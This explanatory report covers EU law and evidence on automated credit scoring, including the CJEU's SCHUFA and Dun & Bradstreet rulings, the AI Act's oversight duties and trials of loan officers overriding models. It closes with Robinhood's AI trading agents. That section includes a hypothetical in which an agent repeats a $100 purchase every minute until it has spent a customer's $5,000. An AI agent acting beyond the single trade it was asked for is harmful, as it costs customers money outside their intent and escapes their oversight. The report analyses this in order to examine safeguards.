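SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, collects people's payment records and sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay, based on how similar people have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders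 made the actual decisions.

The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case, C-634/21, to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The judgment of 7 December 2023, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), considers the three conditions in Article 22 in turn:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
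- **It must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score, so nobody disputed this.
- **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA's position was that only the lender made a decision, and the judges wanted to close the gap this would have left. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which understood the score. She could have demanded one from the lender, but lenders generally don't know how a bureau calculates its scores.

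Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, points out that the ruling depends heavily on the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks behave. Suppose two banks buy the same score, and each receives 1,000 applications from people who fall below its cut-off. One bank refuses 980 of them. The other also reads their bank statements and refuses 600. The score is very probably a decision for the first bank's applicants and possibly not for the second's, although SCHUFA did the same calculation for both. The CJEU did not set a refusal rate above which a score counts as a decision, and a bureau may not know how each customer uses its scores.

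### Finding a lawful basis

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. A bureau whose score counts as a decision therefore needs one of the three exceptions. Consent is a weak basis if people can't get a loan without giving it, and the contract exception is hard to apply because the applicant's contract is with the lender.

That leaves national law. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision was good enough, since it regulated how firms use scores but not how bureaux produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but said a national law must require suitable statistical methods and measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and must guarantee the rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. In practice, a bureau would need staff who can correct a score, and a lender would need staff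 who can approve a loan despite a bad score.

### The explanation an applicant can demand

The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer, known as CK, as a poor risk. It later gave CK a score that suggested very good credit, contradicting the refusal, and said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision thought the bureau had done enough.

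A court in Vienna then appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to disclose a year of other people's scores so CK could check whether the bureau had applied the formula consistently.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person has a right to a concise and understandable explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. But a firm can't refuse to explain a model because it is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

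Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU rejected this blanket rule. A firm must show the information it wants to keep secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores the expert wanted.

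### Two explanations of the same refusal

Suppose a lender estimates the probability p that an applicant will default from two facts. One is whether the applicant has an unpaid bill on record (u is 1 if so and 0 if not), and the other is the share c of their credit card limits that they have used:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3.42 + 0.5u + 1.2c

An applicant with an unpaid bill who has used 92% of their card limits has a z of about −1.82, which gives a default probability of 14%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%. This explanation would fail the CJEU's test:

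> We assessed your application by logistic regression, using p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z = −3.42 + 0.5u + 1.2c. Your result was above our threshold.

This one would probably pass:

> We refused your application because our system estimated a 14% chance that you would not repay, and our limit is 10%. The system bases its estimate on how past borrowers with similar records behaved. It used two facts from your credit bureau file: an unpaid phone bill from March and card balances at 92% of your limits. Without the unpaid bill, or with card balances at 50% of your limits, the estimate would have been 9% and you would have passed. If the file is wrong or you want to add something, a loan officer will review the decision and can change it.

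The first letter is accurate, and a statistician could work out everything in the second letter from it. Most applicants could not, and it does not even say what u and c stand for. The second letter lets the applicant check the phone bill and decide whether to contest the refusal. (An American denial notice could give the same two reasons without saying how much either would have to change.)

Real models are harder to explain. If a gradient-boosted model has 300 inputs, there may be thousands of combinations of changes that would have led to approval, and the lender has to choose which ones to mention. It could choose those that are easiest to defend and leave out a questionable input such as the applicant's postcode. A regulator with access to the model could detect this by changing the postcode and rerunning the application, but an applicant could not.

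German authorities were already fining lenders over poor explanations before the 2025 ruling. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good SCHUFA score. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

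The GDPR protects individuals mainly when a firm uses data about them, whereas the AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates how firms design and test AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which are lawful but come with extra duties. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establishing their credit score.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies systems that score people for mortgages, consumer loans or housing as high-risk. It excludes systems that assess only companies, even if they also check the owner who backs the company's loan. The Commission released the draft for comment in May and the consultation closed in July, but a final version does not appear to have been published.

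The credit-scoring category excludes AI systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud. A tool that looks for forged payslips is exempt even if the lender later uses its findings to judge the applicant. The exemption does not cover checks for money laundering, but these normally fall outside the category anyway, unless the system also helps to assess creditworthiness.

More surprisingly, the Act does not treat a system that only sets interest rates as high-risk, even if it uses the applicant's credit score. If the same system both scores applicants and sets their rates, the whole system is high-risk. An applicant offered a loan at 29% instead of 9% may be unable to afford it, which for that person is much the same as a refusal.

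Adding a human reviewer does not remove high-risk status. The Act exempts some systems with minor roles, such as those that carry out a narrow procedural task. However, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that this exemption never covers profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate people. The CJEU has held that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, so credit scores will rarely, if ever, qualify for the exemption.

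The Commission also intends to assess linked systems together. Under the European draft, a language model that reads payslips for a credit model would count with it as a single high-risk system if their combined output influenced the lending decision. The American guidance of April 2026 does not cover such a language model.

### Duties of providers and lenders

The AI Act gives most design duties to the provider, the firm that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The firm that uses the system is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

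The provider must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and under strict conditions it may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find them. The system must automatically log events while it operates, so that an investigator can trace what happened.

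Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that its human overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also make them aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. The deployer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this, a requirement that resembles the "effective challenge" American bank regulators recommend.

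Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used. Before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The lender must describe how it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then notify the regulator of the results.

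The Act does not say how to measure these risks. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that the Commission has provided for EU-funded AI researchers. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Lenders could sensibly adopt the ban on averaging, since a low risk to applicants' privacy could otherwise make a serious risk of discrimination look moderate.

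### How the duties fit existing bank rules

Banks already do much of this under other laws. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which promotes consistent bank supervision across the EU, compared the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring with existing law. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, it found these matches:

| AI Act duty on the lender | Existing duty on banks and payment firms |
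|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Identify, manage, monitor and report risks under the Capital Requirements Directive |
| Keep logs | Keep records under the Capital Requirements Regulation and the payment services directive |
| Report serious incidents | Report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act |

Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The EBA planned to spend 2026 and 2027 helping financial supervisors and AI regulators cooperate. It published its findings in November 2025, and the European Parliament passed a resolution four days later. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* says that both institutions stressed proportionate rules without unnecessary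 burdens.

The match is less complete than the table suggests, because the bank rules exist mainly to keep banks solvent and their IT systems running. A model that wrongly refuses 5,000 good applicants costs the bank some profit but doesn't endanger it, so a risk report might hardly mention those applicants. The impact assessment is meant to make the lender consider them. A credit bureau such as SCHUFA isn't a bank, so it also can't rely on existing bank controls in the same way.

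### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A firm that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so firms had good reason to wait for them. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated), reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

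The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid most of these duties for years, although the GDPR would still apply.

### Why trading systems are not on the list

Annex III does not include systems that trade shares or choose investments. The Commission's draft also excludes the credit checks behind some investment services, because the Commission does not regard buying securities, margin trading (buying them with borrowed money) or complex financial instruments as essential services. Under the draft, the high-risk category covers a system that decides whether somebody may borrow €500 for a washing machine but not one that decides whether the same person may borrow €20,000 to buy shares. An investor who adds €20,000 of savings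 to that loan loses all of those savings if the shares halve in value.

The main argument for listing credit scoring but not trading as high-risk is that the Act's list is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Being refused a mortgage or a bank account may shut someone out of ordinary life in a way that being unable to trade on margin does not. MiFID II also already requires trading firms to test, limit and monitor their algorithms. Knight Capital and Citigroup needed better limits on orders, and a fundamental rights assessment would not have prevented either firm's trading accident.

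Critics argue that faulty investment systems also harm ordinary people, through their pensions and savings, and some want the Act to cover all financial services. Their case is stronger for portfolio models than for trading algorithms, because MiFID II's rules on algorithmic trading focus on orders, and the error in AXA Rosenberg's model produced orders that looked normal. A duty to test the model and investigate anomalies might have helped. But extending the whole high-risk regime to investment funds would also impose duties meant to protect people scored by a system, which make little sense for a fund choosing between two oil companies.

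The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the areas already listed and only where the risk is to health, safety or fundamental rights. Market stability is not one of these grounds, so adding trading systems for that reason would probably require new legislation.

### How SCHUFA and lenders have responded

After the 2023 ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered its scores important but did not usually base a decision on them alone. The Wiesbaden court, however, had found that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. SCHUFA had an obvious interest in its version, because Article 22 would not cover its scores unless lenders relied strongly on them. SCHUFA has also developed a simpler score with 12 criteria, each worth a set number of points, so that people can work out their own result. This gives people more detail than the broad description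 OQ received.

In 2024, the German government proposed a new legal basis for scoring. The bill would have banned the use of home addresses and data from social networks, but parliament did not pass it before the early election of February 2025.

Banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, revived its AI task force to prepare comments on the Commission's guidelines. DLA Piper expects some in the industry to argue that including mortgages and general consumer loans goes too far. It also says that financial firms, which have used statistical formulas for decades, still have trouble working out which of their systems count as AI.

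### Does a nominal reviewer satisfy the law?

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* says this condition has long worried lawyers. A lender could pay somebody to click "confirm" on every refusal and argue that a human had made the decision, even if that employee handled 400 files in an eight-hour day and had only 72 seconds for each.

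Official guidelines on the GDPR from 2018 require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture does not count as review. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after what the court considered little more than symbolic human involvement.

The SCHUFA ruling also makes the tactic of having an employee confirm a score less useful when the score comes from a credit bureau. If the lender's employee nearly always follows the score, the bureau has already made the decision, regardless of what the employee enters. Hamburg's data protection authority sees a parallel with other AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. But the CJEU has not yet ruled on a lender that produces its own score and has an employee confirm it.

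Newer laws depend less on whether a decision is "solely" automated. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can demand an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. The AI Act's oversight duties will likewise apply whether or not a person makes the final decision.

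None of these laws sets a minimum review time per file or a rate at which reviewers should disagree with the system. An applicant can't tell whether the reviewer read the file, but a regulator could ask the lender how long reviews take and how many refusals the reviewers reverse. If they reversed only 3 of 1,000, the regulator would have reason to be suspicious, though the score might also be very good. The regulator would therefore need to know whether reviewers improve decisions when they overrule the score, which researchers have tested in field trials.

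## Trials of loan officers who can overrule an algorithm

European law gives a refused borrower the right to ask for a person to review the decision, but that review can make the decision better or worse. Several lenders have given researchers the data to measure the effect. The most informative trials randomly choose which lenders or applications get more human judgement, so the borrowers in each group should be alike.

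### A slider for suppliers

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets a business customer pay later. The 428 suppliers in their trial subscribed to Credit2B, a credit-scoring company. Its neural network estimated the chance that each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit line, the most the customer should owe. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers and relied heavily on these recommendations.

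On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider that let staff raise or lower a credit line to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. The researchers compared how the two groups changed between October 2018 and February 2019.

The gap between actual and recommended credit grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments to them fell 13% more than late payments to the other group. This improvement came from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies on social media.

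Payments got worse with the slider among customers that many suppliers competed for. Suppliers may have knowingly accepted this, because their orders grew 68% more than the other group's. However, the data do not show which customers placed the extra orders.

The control group also used judgement. Across the sample, actual credit differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, so the trial compares more discretion with less discretion. The trial lasted only two months, and the researchers did not register their subgroups in advance. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board. The evidence for the overall improvement is fairly solid, but the finding about social media needs to be repeated elsewhere.

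### Car loans split between people and software

A large American car lender got better results when software replaced people entirely. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes how the lender randomly assigned each application to an automated system or a human underwriter, an employee who decides on loans and their terms. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

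The human underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%, and the software's loans were 2.7 percentage points more profitable, a relative gain of 10.2%. The software's loans had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, but its borrowers were still 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. The software did better on riskier and more complex loans, where experience might have been expected to help most.

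Pay explains part of the software's advantage over human underwriters. High-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and a higher interest rate, so the limit on a $20,000 car was $25,000. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters made unusually many loans just below this limit. Among those loans, the software's advantage in default rates after three years was 8 percentage points larger than elsewhere. Indarte (2021), in slides also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that the underwriters earned about $41 per contract on average, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. Complex loans may be easier to manipulate to fit the rules, in which case underwriters' poor results on them are weaker evidence about human ability than they seem.

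The trial took place in a stable economy. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. No lender had randomised its applications, so Khoei used credit-score thresholds above which lenders were much more likely to automate the decision. If a lender's threshold is 700, applicants at 698 and 702 are nearly identical, but software decides more of the applications at 702. Automated decisions led to fewer defaults before the pandemic and more defaults in the three quarters after it began. The deterioration was concentrated among the poorest borrowers. Khoei suggests that people adapted faster than models trained on calmer years, which is plausible, but the data don't include the underwriters' reasoning.

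### When an override pays

A loan officer can improve on a model whose probabilities are right only by using information the model was not given. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, gives the examples of a temporary drop in income during parental leave and property that could serve as collateral.

The fact must also be strong enough to change the decision. Take the lender from earlier sections, which earns $800 on a repaid loan and loses $6,400 on a default. It breaks even when the odds of default are 1 to 8. If the model puts the default probability at p, and a warning sign is r times as common among defaulters as among people who repay, refusing the applicant pays when

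r × p/(1 − p) > 1/8

For an applicant at 8%, r has to exceed 1.4, rising to 2.4 at 5% and 6.1 at 2%. Vague unease may justify refusing a borderline applicant, but not one with a very low predicted risk.

An officer can have a useful fact and still give it too much weight, so overrides have to be judged by the default rate among the applicants concerned. Refusing applicants whom the model approved raises profit if more than one in nine would have defaulted, and approving applicants whom it refused raises profit if fewer than one in nine default. An officer can therefore be wrong about most refusals and still raise profit, but has to be right about nearly every approval.

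For example, a model receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 36 default. Officers then override 100 of the decisions, refusing 60 of the approved applicants and approving 40 of the refused ones.

| | Model alone | Helpful overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be defaulters among the 60 refused | – | 12 | 3 |
| Defaulters among the 40 approved | – | 2 | 8 |
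| Loans made | 600 | 580 | 580 |
| Defaults | 36 | 26 | 41 |
| Losses on defaults | $230,400 | $166,400 | $262,400 |
| Profit after those losses | $220,800 | $276,800 | $168,800 |

The helpful officers were right in only 50 of their 100 overrides (12 refusals and 38 approvals). They still added $56,000, because avoiding one default is worth as much as making eight good loans. Paying the officers $50 an hour to review all 1,000 files, at ten minutes each, would reduce that gain by about $8,300.

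### Repayments that nobody observes

A bank with the harmful officers would see 41 defaults, but it would not know that the officers had turned away 57 good customers, because people who get no loan leave no repayment record. This makes officers who refuse a lot of applicants look better than they are. If officers refused 60 of the 600 approved applicants at random, defaults would fall from 36 to about 32, but profit would also fall by about $22,000.

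Random assignment avoids much of this problem. The bank can send 1,000 applications to the model alone and 1,000 similar ones to the model plus officers, then compare profit per application. The first group includes borrowers like those the officers refused, so the comparison counts their repayments.

The 10.2% gain at the car lender is in profit per loan, which covers only the roughly 7% of applications that became loans. It does not show which method earned more in total, because the totals would have been equal if the human underwriters had made 10.2% more loans of the same size. Indarte adds that, without data on rejected applicants, outsiders cannot fully check that the assignment was random.

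Even a perfect trial can't show whether applicants whom both groups refuse would have repaid their loans. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a few of them at random. If 20% of these borrowers defaulted, 100 such loans would cost the bank $64,000. That might be worth paying once, but few lenders will want to pay it every year.

The other difficulty is that officers choose which cases to override, and they tend to choose doubtful ones. Suppose the applicants they approve against the model's recommendation default at 9%, compared with 6% for the model's own approvals. The officers would look worse than the model even if their additional loans were profitable. Costello and colleagues avoided this comparison by randomising access to the slider and measuring each supplier's whole portfolio. They therefore measured the effect of having the option to override. Their result can't identify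 which adjustments were good, particularly since Credit2B did not save the slider positions, and it does not predict what would happen if managers demanded twice as many adjustments.

Lenders can learn more by assigning cases at random to officers who differ in strictness. If a strict officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 36 default, while a lenient one approves 700 of a similar 1,000 and 54 default, the extra 100 loans account for 18 defaults, and at that rate they lose money. This assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves, which is only roughly true when officers look for different things.

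### Pay, friends and tired officers at a Chinese lender

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 small-business loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. A machine-learning model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then randomly assigned each case to a loan officer, who usually met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The 24 officers in the sample often overruled the model, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved.

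The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's recommendations. The officers increased profit by an average of 0.21% of the amount lent per loan, but they reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution, as a percentage of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer recorded that family might support the borrower | +0.46 |
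| Officer wrote unusually long comments | +0.37 |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
| Working days around holidays | −0.38 |
| Officer had fallen behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The average gain is weak evidence for human review. The company had no comparison group in which the model decided alone, so the researchers had to estimate what the model's loans would have earned. They assumed that borrowers would have defaulted equally often under the model's terms. The officers' gain came mainly from approving credit lines that were 27% larger on average. The lender also nearly always recovered its principal, partly by pressing borrowers' relatives and business contacts, so the study cannot show whether officers are good at spotting defaulters.

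The differences between circumstances are more informative. The hometown result is the most convincing because borrowers were randomly assigned to officers, so whether they met one from their own town was largely chance. The other results could partly reflect which borrowers apply at busy times or already have other debts.

In July 2024 the company began to judge officers equally on the number of loans they approved and on defaults. Information about family support and business prospects then became more valuable, and hometown ties did less harm, but tiredness and second-guessing the model on complicated borrowers did more. Chen and colleagues compare two halves of one year, so other changes at the company may have contributed to these differences, including the separation of the lending and sales departments at around the same time.

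### Trusting the model too much or too little

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A high rate of agreement with a good model doesn't prove either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) separates them in a laboratory loan task by having people decide, see the model's advice and decide again. Participants over-relied on the model, switching from a right answer to its wrong one, whether they got explanations on a dashboard or in a conversation. Conversations run by a language model made the problem worse, which suggests that a fluent explanation can persuade people without helping them notice a mistake.

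Better models can also make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters given better AI spent less time on each CV and judged candidates less accurately than those given worse AI. Loan officers may differ from recruiters, but they have the same incentive to skip checks, which take effort and usually turn up no problems. That incentive also led Citigroup's trader to dismiss warnings.

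People often rely too little on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed the human alternative. In lending, nearly all the mistakes people see are approved loans that defaulted, so an officer who loses faith in a model is likely to become too strict.

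Explanations seem to help professionals in the field. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. According to Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Lu, the explanations hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made their overrides more accurate. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated factors contradicted one another. Working with the algorithm, they refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The interview does not give the sizes of these effects.

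In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company and found that evaluators made the best decisions when they had both the machine's explanation and a lot of information about the applicant. The combination seems to have made them think again instead of accepting their first impression or the score.

### Do overrides add or remove bias?

A reviewer can correct a model's bias only by rejecting its biased advice more often than its fair advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers do this. In their experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice about 55% of the time in both cases, so they often overruled it but did not filter out the discrimination. The fair AI reduced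 gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to a summary by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025).

It also matters whether officers override the model to approve a loan or to refuse one. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender that flags the model's uncertain predictions for a person to review. If the model is uncertain because it has seen few people like the applicant, an officer who knows the applicant's circumstances can approve a good loan that might otherwise be refused. A prejudiced officer can also use the review to turn down somebody whom the model would have approved. At the microloan company, however, Lu and Zhang found less gender bias when evaluators had both plentiful information and explanations.

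Some apparent prejudice comes from how a lender measures its staff. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random. Comparing lenient examiners with strict ones isolates the borderline applicants, who only just got a loan. If examiners treat everyone alike, borderline immigrants should be about as profitable as other borderline applicants. Borderline immigrants and older borderline applicants were both more profitable over the long run, which means that examiners had held them to a higher standard. The bias disappeared on the short-run measure that the lender used to evaluate examiners. Replacing the examiners with a model trained on that measure could easily preserve the bias.

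### Where human review has measurable value

The results of the trade-credit and car-loan trials seem to conflict on difficult cases because the cases are difficult in different ways. A complex car loan involves many recorded facts that are hard to weigh together, and software weighs them better. When a small private company has no public accounts, little about it is on file, but the supplier's staff may know the owner. The measured benefit of human review is clearest for such companies, when the reviewer has learned something about them.

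Good, though less direct, evidence also supports human review when the economy has just changed in a way the model's training data do not cover, and for refused applicants when the reviewer can see the model's reasons. A lender could send those cases to people and leave most of the rest to the model, while still assigning a small share at random to detect changes in how well people perform relative to the model.

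## Robinhood opens customer accounts to AI agents

Since 27 May 2026, customers of the American broker Robinhood have been able to let an AI agent trade shares for them. The only reviewer is the customer, who may be at work or asleep when the agent trades, whereas trained staff reviewed the model's recommendations in the lending trials. Robinhood built the connection and passes on the orders, but its terms make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does.

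### How the accounts work

At first customers had to use an agent from another company, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. The agent connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside data and services. Robinhood (2026) said at the launch that the agent can trade only with money the customer deposits in a separate account.

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can see the balances, positions, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The separate account limits how much money the agent can lose, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking this information. Once the data reach the AI company, that company's terms apply to them.

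The agent can trade without the customer's approval if the customer has told it not to ask. Robinhood sends the customer a phone notification whenever the agent trades, shows the agent's activity and profits in the app, and provides a button that disconnects it. Agents are also supposed to preview orders "when appropriate", which is too vague for a customer to rely on.

Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. It also warns that their strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time, though it promises customers round-the-clock oversight in the same announcement. Robinhood says that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can look up what the customer asked for and what the agent did. But a customer's conversation with an outside agent takes place on another company's system, so it is unclear how complete Robinhood's record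 would be.

### One order from instruction to execution

Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, gives "Buy $200 of Ford stock" as an example of a simple instruction. To carry it out, an agent uses a series of Robinhood tools. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for looking up a price, simulating an order, placing it and cancelling it.

| Step | Who could stop the order |
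|---|---|
| The customer gives the instruction | The customer |
| The agent checks Ford's price and the cash in the account | The AI company, if it has trained the model to question doubtful requests |
| The agent simulates the order and receives any warnings | The agent |
| The agent shows the customer a preview, unless told not to ask | The customer |
| The agent places the order with Robinhood | Robinhood, for example if the account is short of cash |
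| Robinhood sends the order to a trading firm or an exchange | The firm or exchange, if the order fails its checks or trading has paused |
| Robinhood notifies the customer of the trade | Nobody, though the customer can sell the shares |

The warnings go to the agent first. It will probably read every line, unlike the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings at once, but it may not identify the ones that would have changed the customer's mind. The simulation is a separate tool, so an agent might also place an order without running it.

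Without the preview, no person sees the order before the trade, and the customer may have given a standing instruction weeks earlier. The broker's later checks under the market access rule would not catch a purchase of the wrong stock, because a $200 purchase would pass them even if the customer had meant General Motors.

Pressing the disconnect button may not cancel an agent's open orders. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which the company wrote for employees testing a later version of the product, disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. The customer terms may differ. An order for a popular share at the market price usually fills too quickly for this to matter. But an agent might have placed 20 orders to buy various shares if their prices fall by 5%. If the customer disconnects the agent and forgets about those orders,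 a sharp fall in the market could still trigger all of them.

### A $100 order that repeats

Robinhood's sample instructions include one to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Suppose a customer deposits $5,000, turns off approvals and gives the agent this instruction. The agent schedules a price check every minute, the highest frequency allowed in the employee-testing terms.

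The share opens 2.5% lower and stays there. At 9:31 the agent finds that the share is down more than 2% and buys $100 of it, which is the one purchase the customer wanted. At 9:32 the share is still down, so the agent buys again. By 10:20 it has made 50 purchases and spent the whole $5,000. If the share then falls another 10%, the customer loses $500 instead of $10.

The fault resembles the one at Knight Capital, where the software had lost the counter that tracked when an order was complete. Roberts reports that customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time, but a limit of $100 per order would allow all 50 purchases. A daily limit of $200 would stop the agent after the second purchase. Requiring the customer to approve each trade would work even better, since the customer would wonder why the agent was asking again.

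Notifications help only if the customer looks at them. In this example, the agent has spent $500 if the customer checks the phone after five minutes, and everything in the account if the customer is in an hour-long meeting. Only the separate account protects the customer without depending on their attention, and it works only because they kept the deposit small.

### From outside agents to an agent in the app

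By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents, according to the technology news site The Information. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers at the time. Many early users were experimenting, and some appeared to use agents mainly for research. Others compared an agent's results with their own or had several agents compete.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had such accounts, about 0.5% of the total, and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but looking up a price also counts as using a tool. That is about 200 uses a day for each customer with such an account, and most are probably not trades.

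The product began with shares, added options within weeks, and now also covers cryptocurrency, according to the comparison site Finder. Agents cannot yet trade futures or event contracts, which pay out if a particular event happens.

In September the company also announced Robinhood Agents, which customers can set up in its app without an outside AI service. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the customer could choose from two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model. The app asks customers to approve each trade unless they turn this setting off. This is an improvement on the May version because many people never change a default.

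Another planned feature, Loops, may weaken the safeguard of customer approval. Loops are standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock, for instance to look for opportunities overnight. Customers who want Loops will have a good reason to turn approvals off, because a Loop is not much use overnight if it has to wait for them to wake up. At the end of October, *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's web page for the product, still listed Loops as coming soon.

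The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents. Roberts expects them to offer built-in agents soon.

Robinhood's announcements give no figures for the agents' returns, losses or mistakes, and The Information wrote in July that it was too early for the firms involved to judge how well agents trade. In an older study of frequent trading, Barber and Odean found in 2000 that the most active American households in their sample earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%. An agent may be more disciplined than those households, or it may make excessive trading easier.

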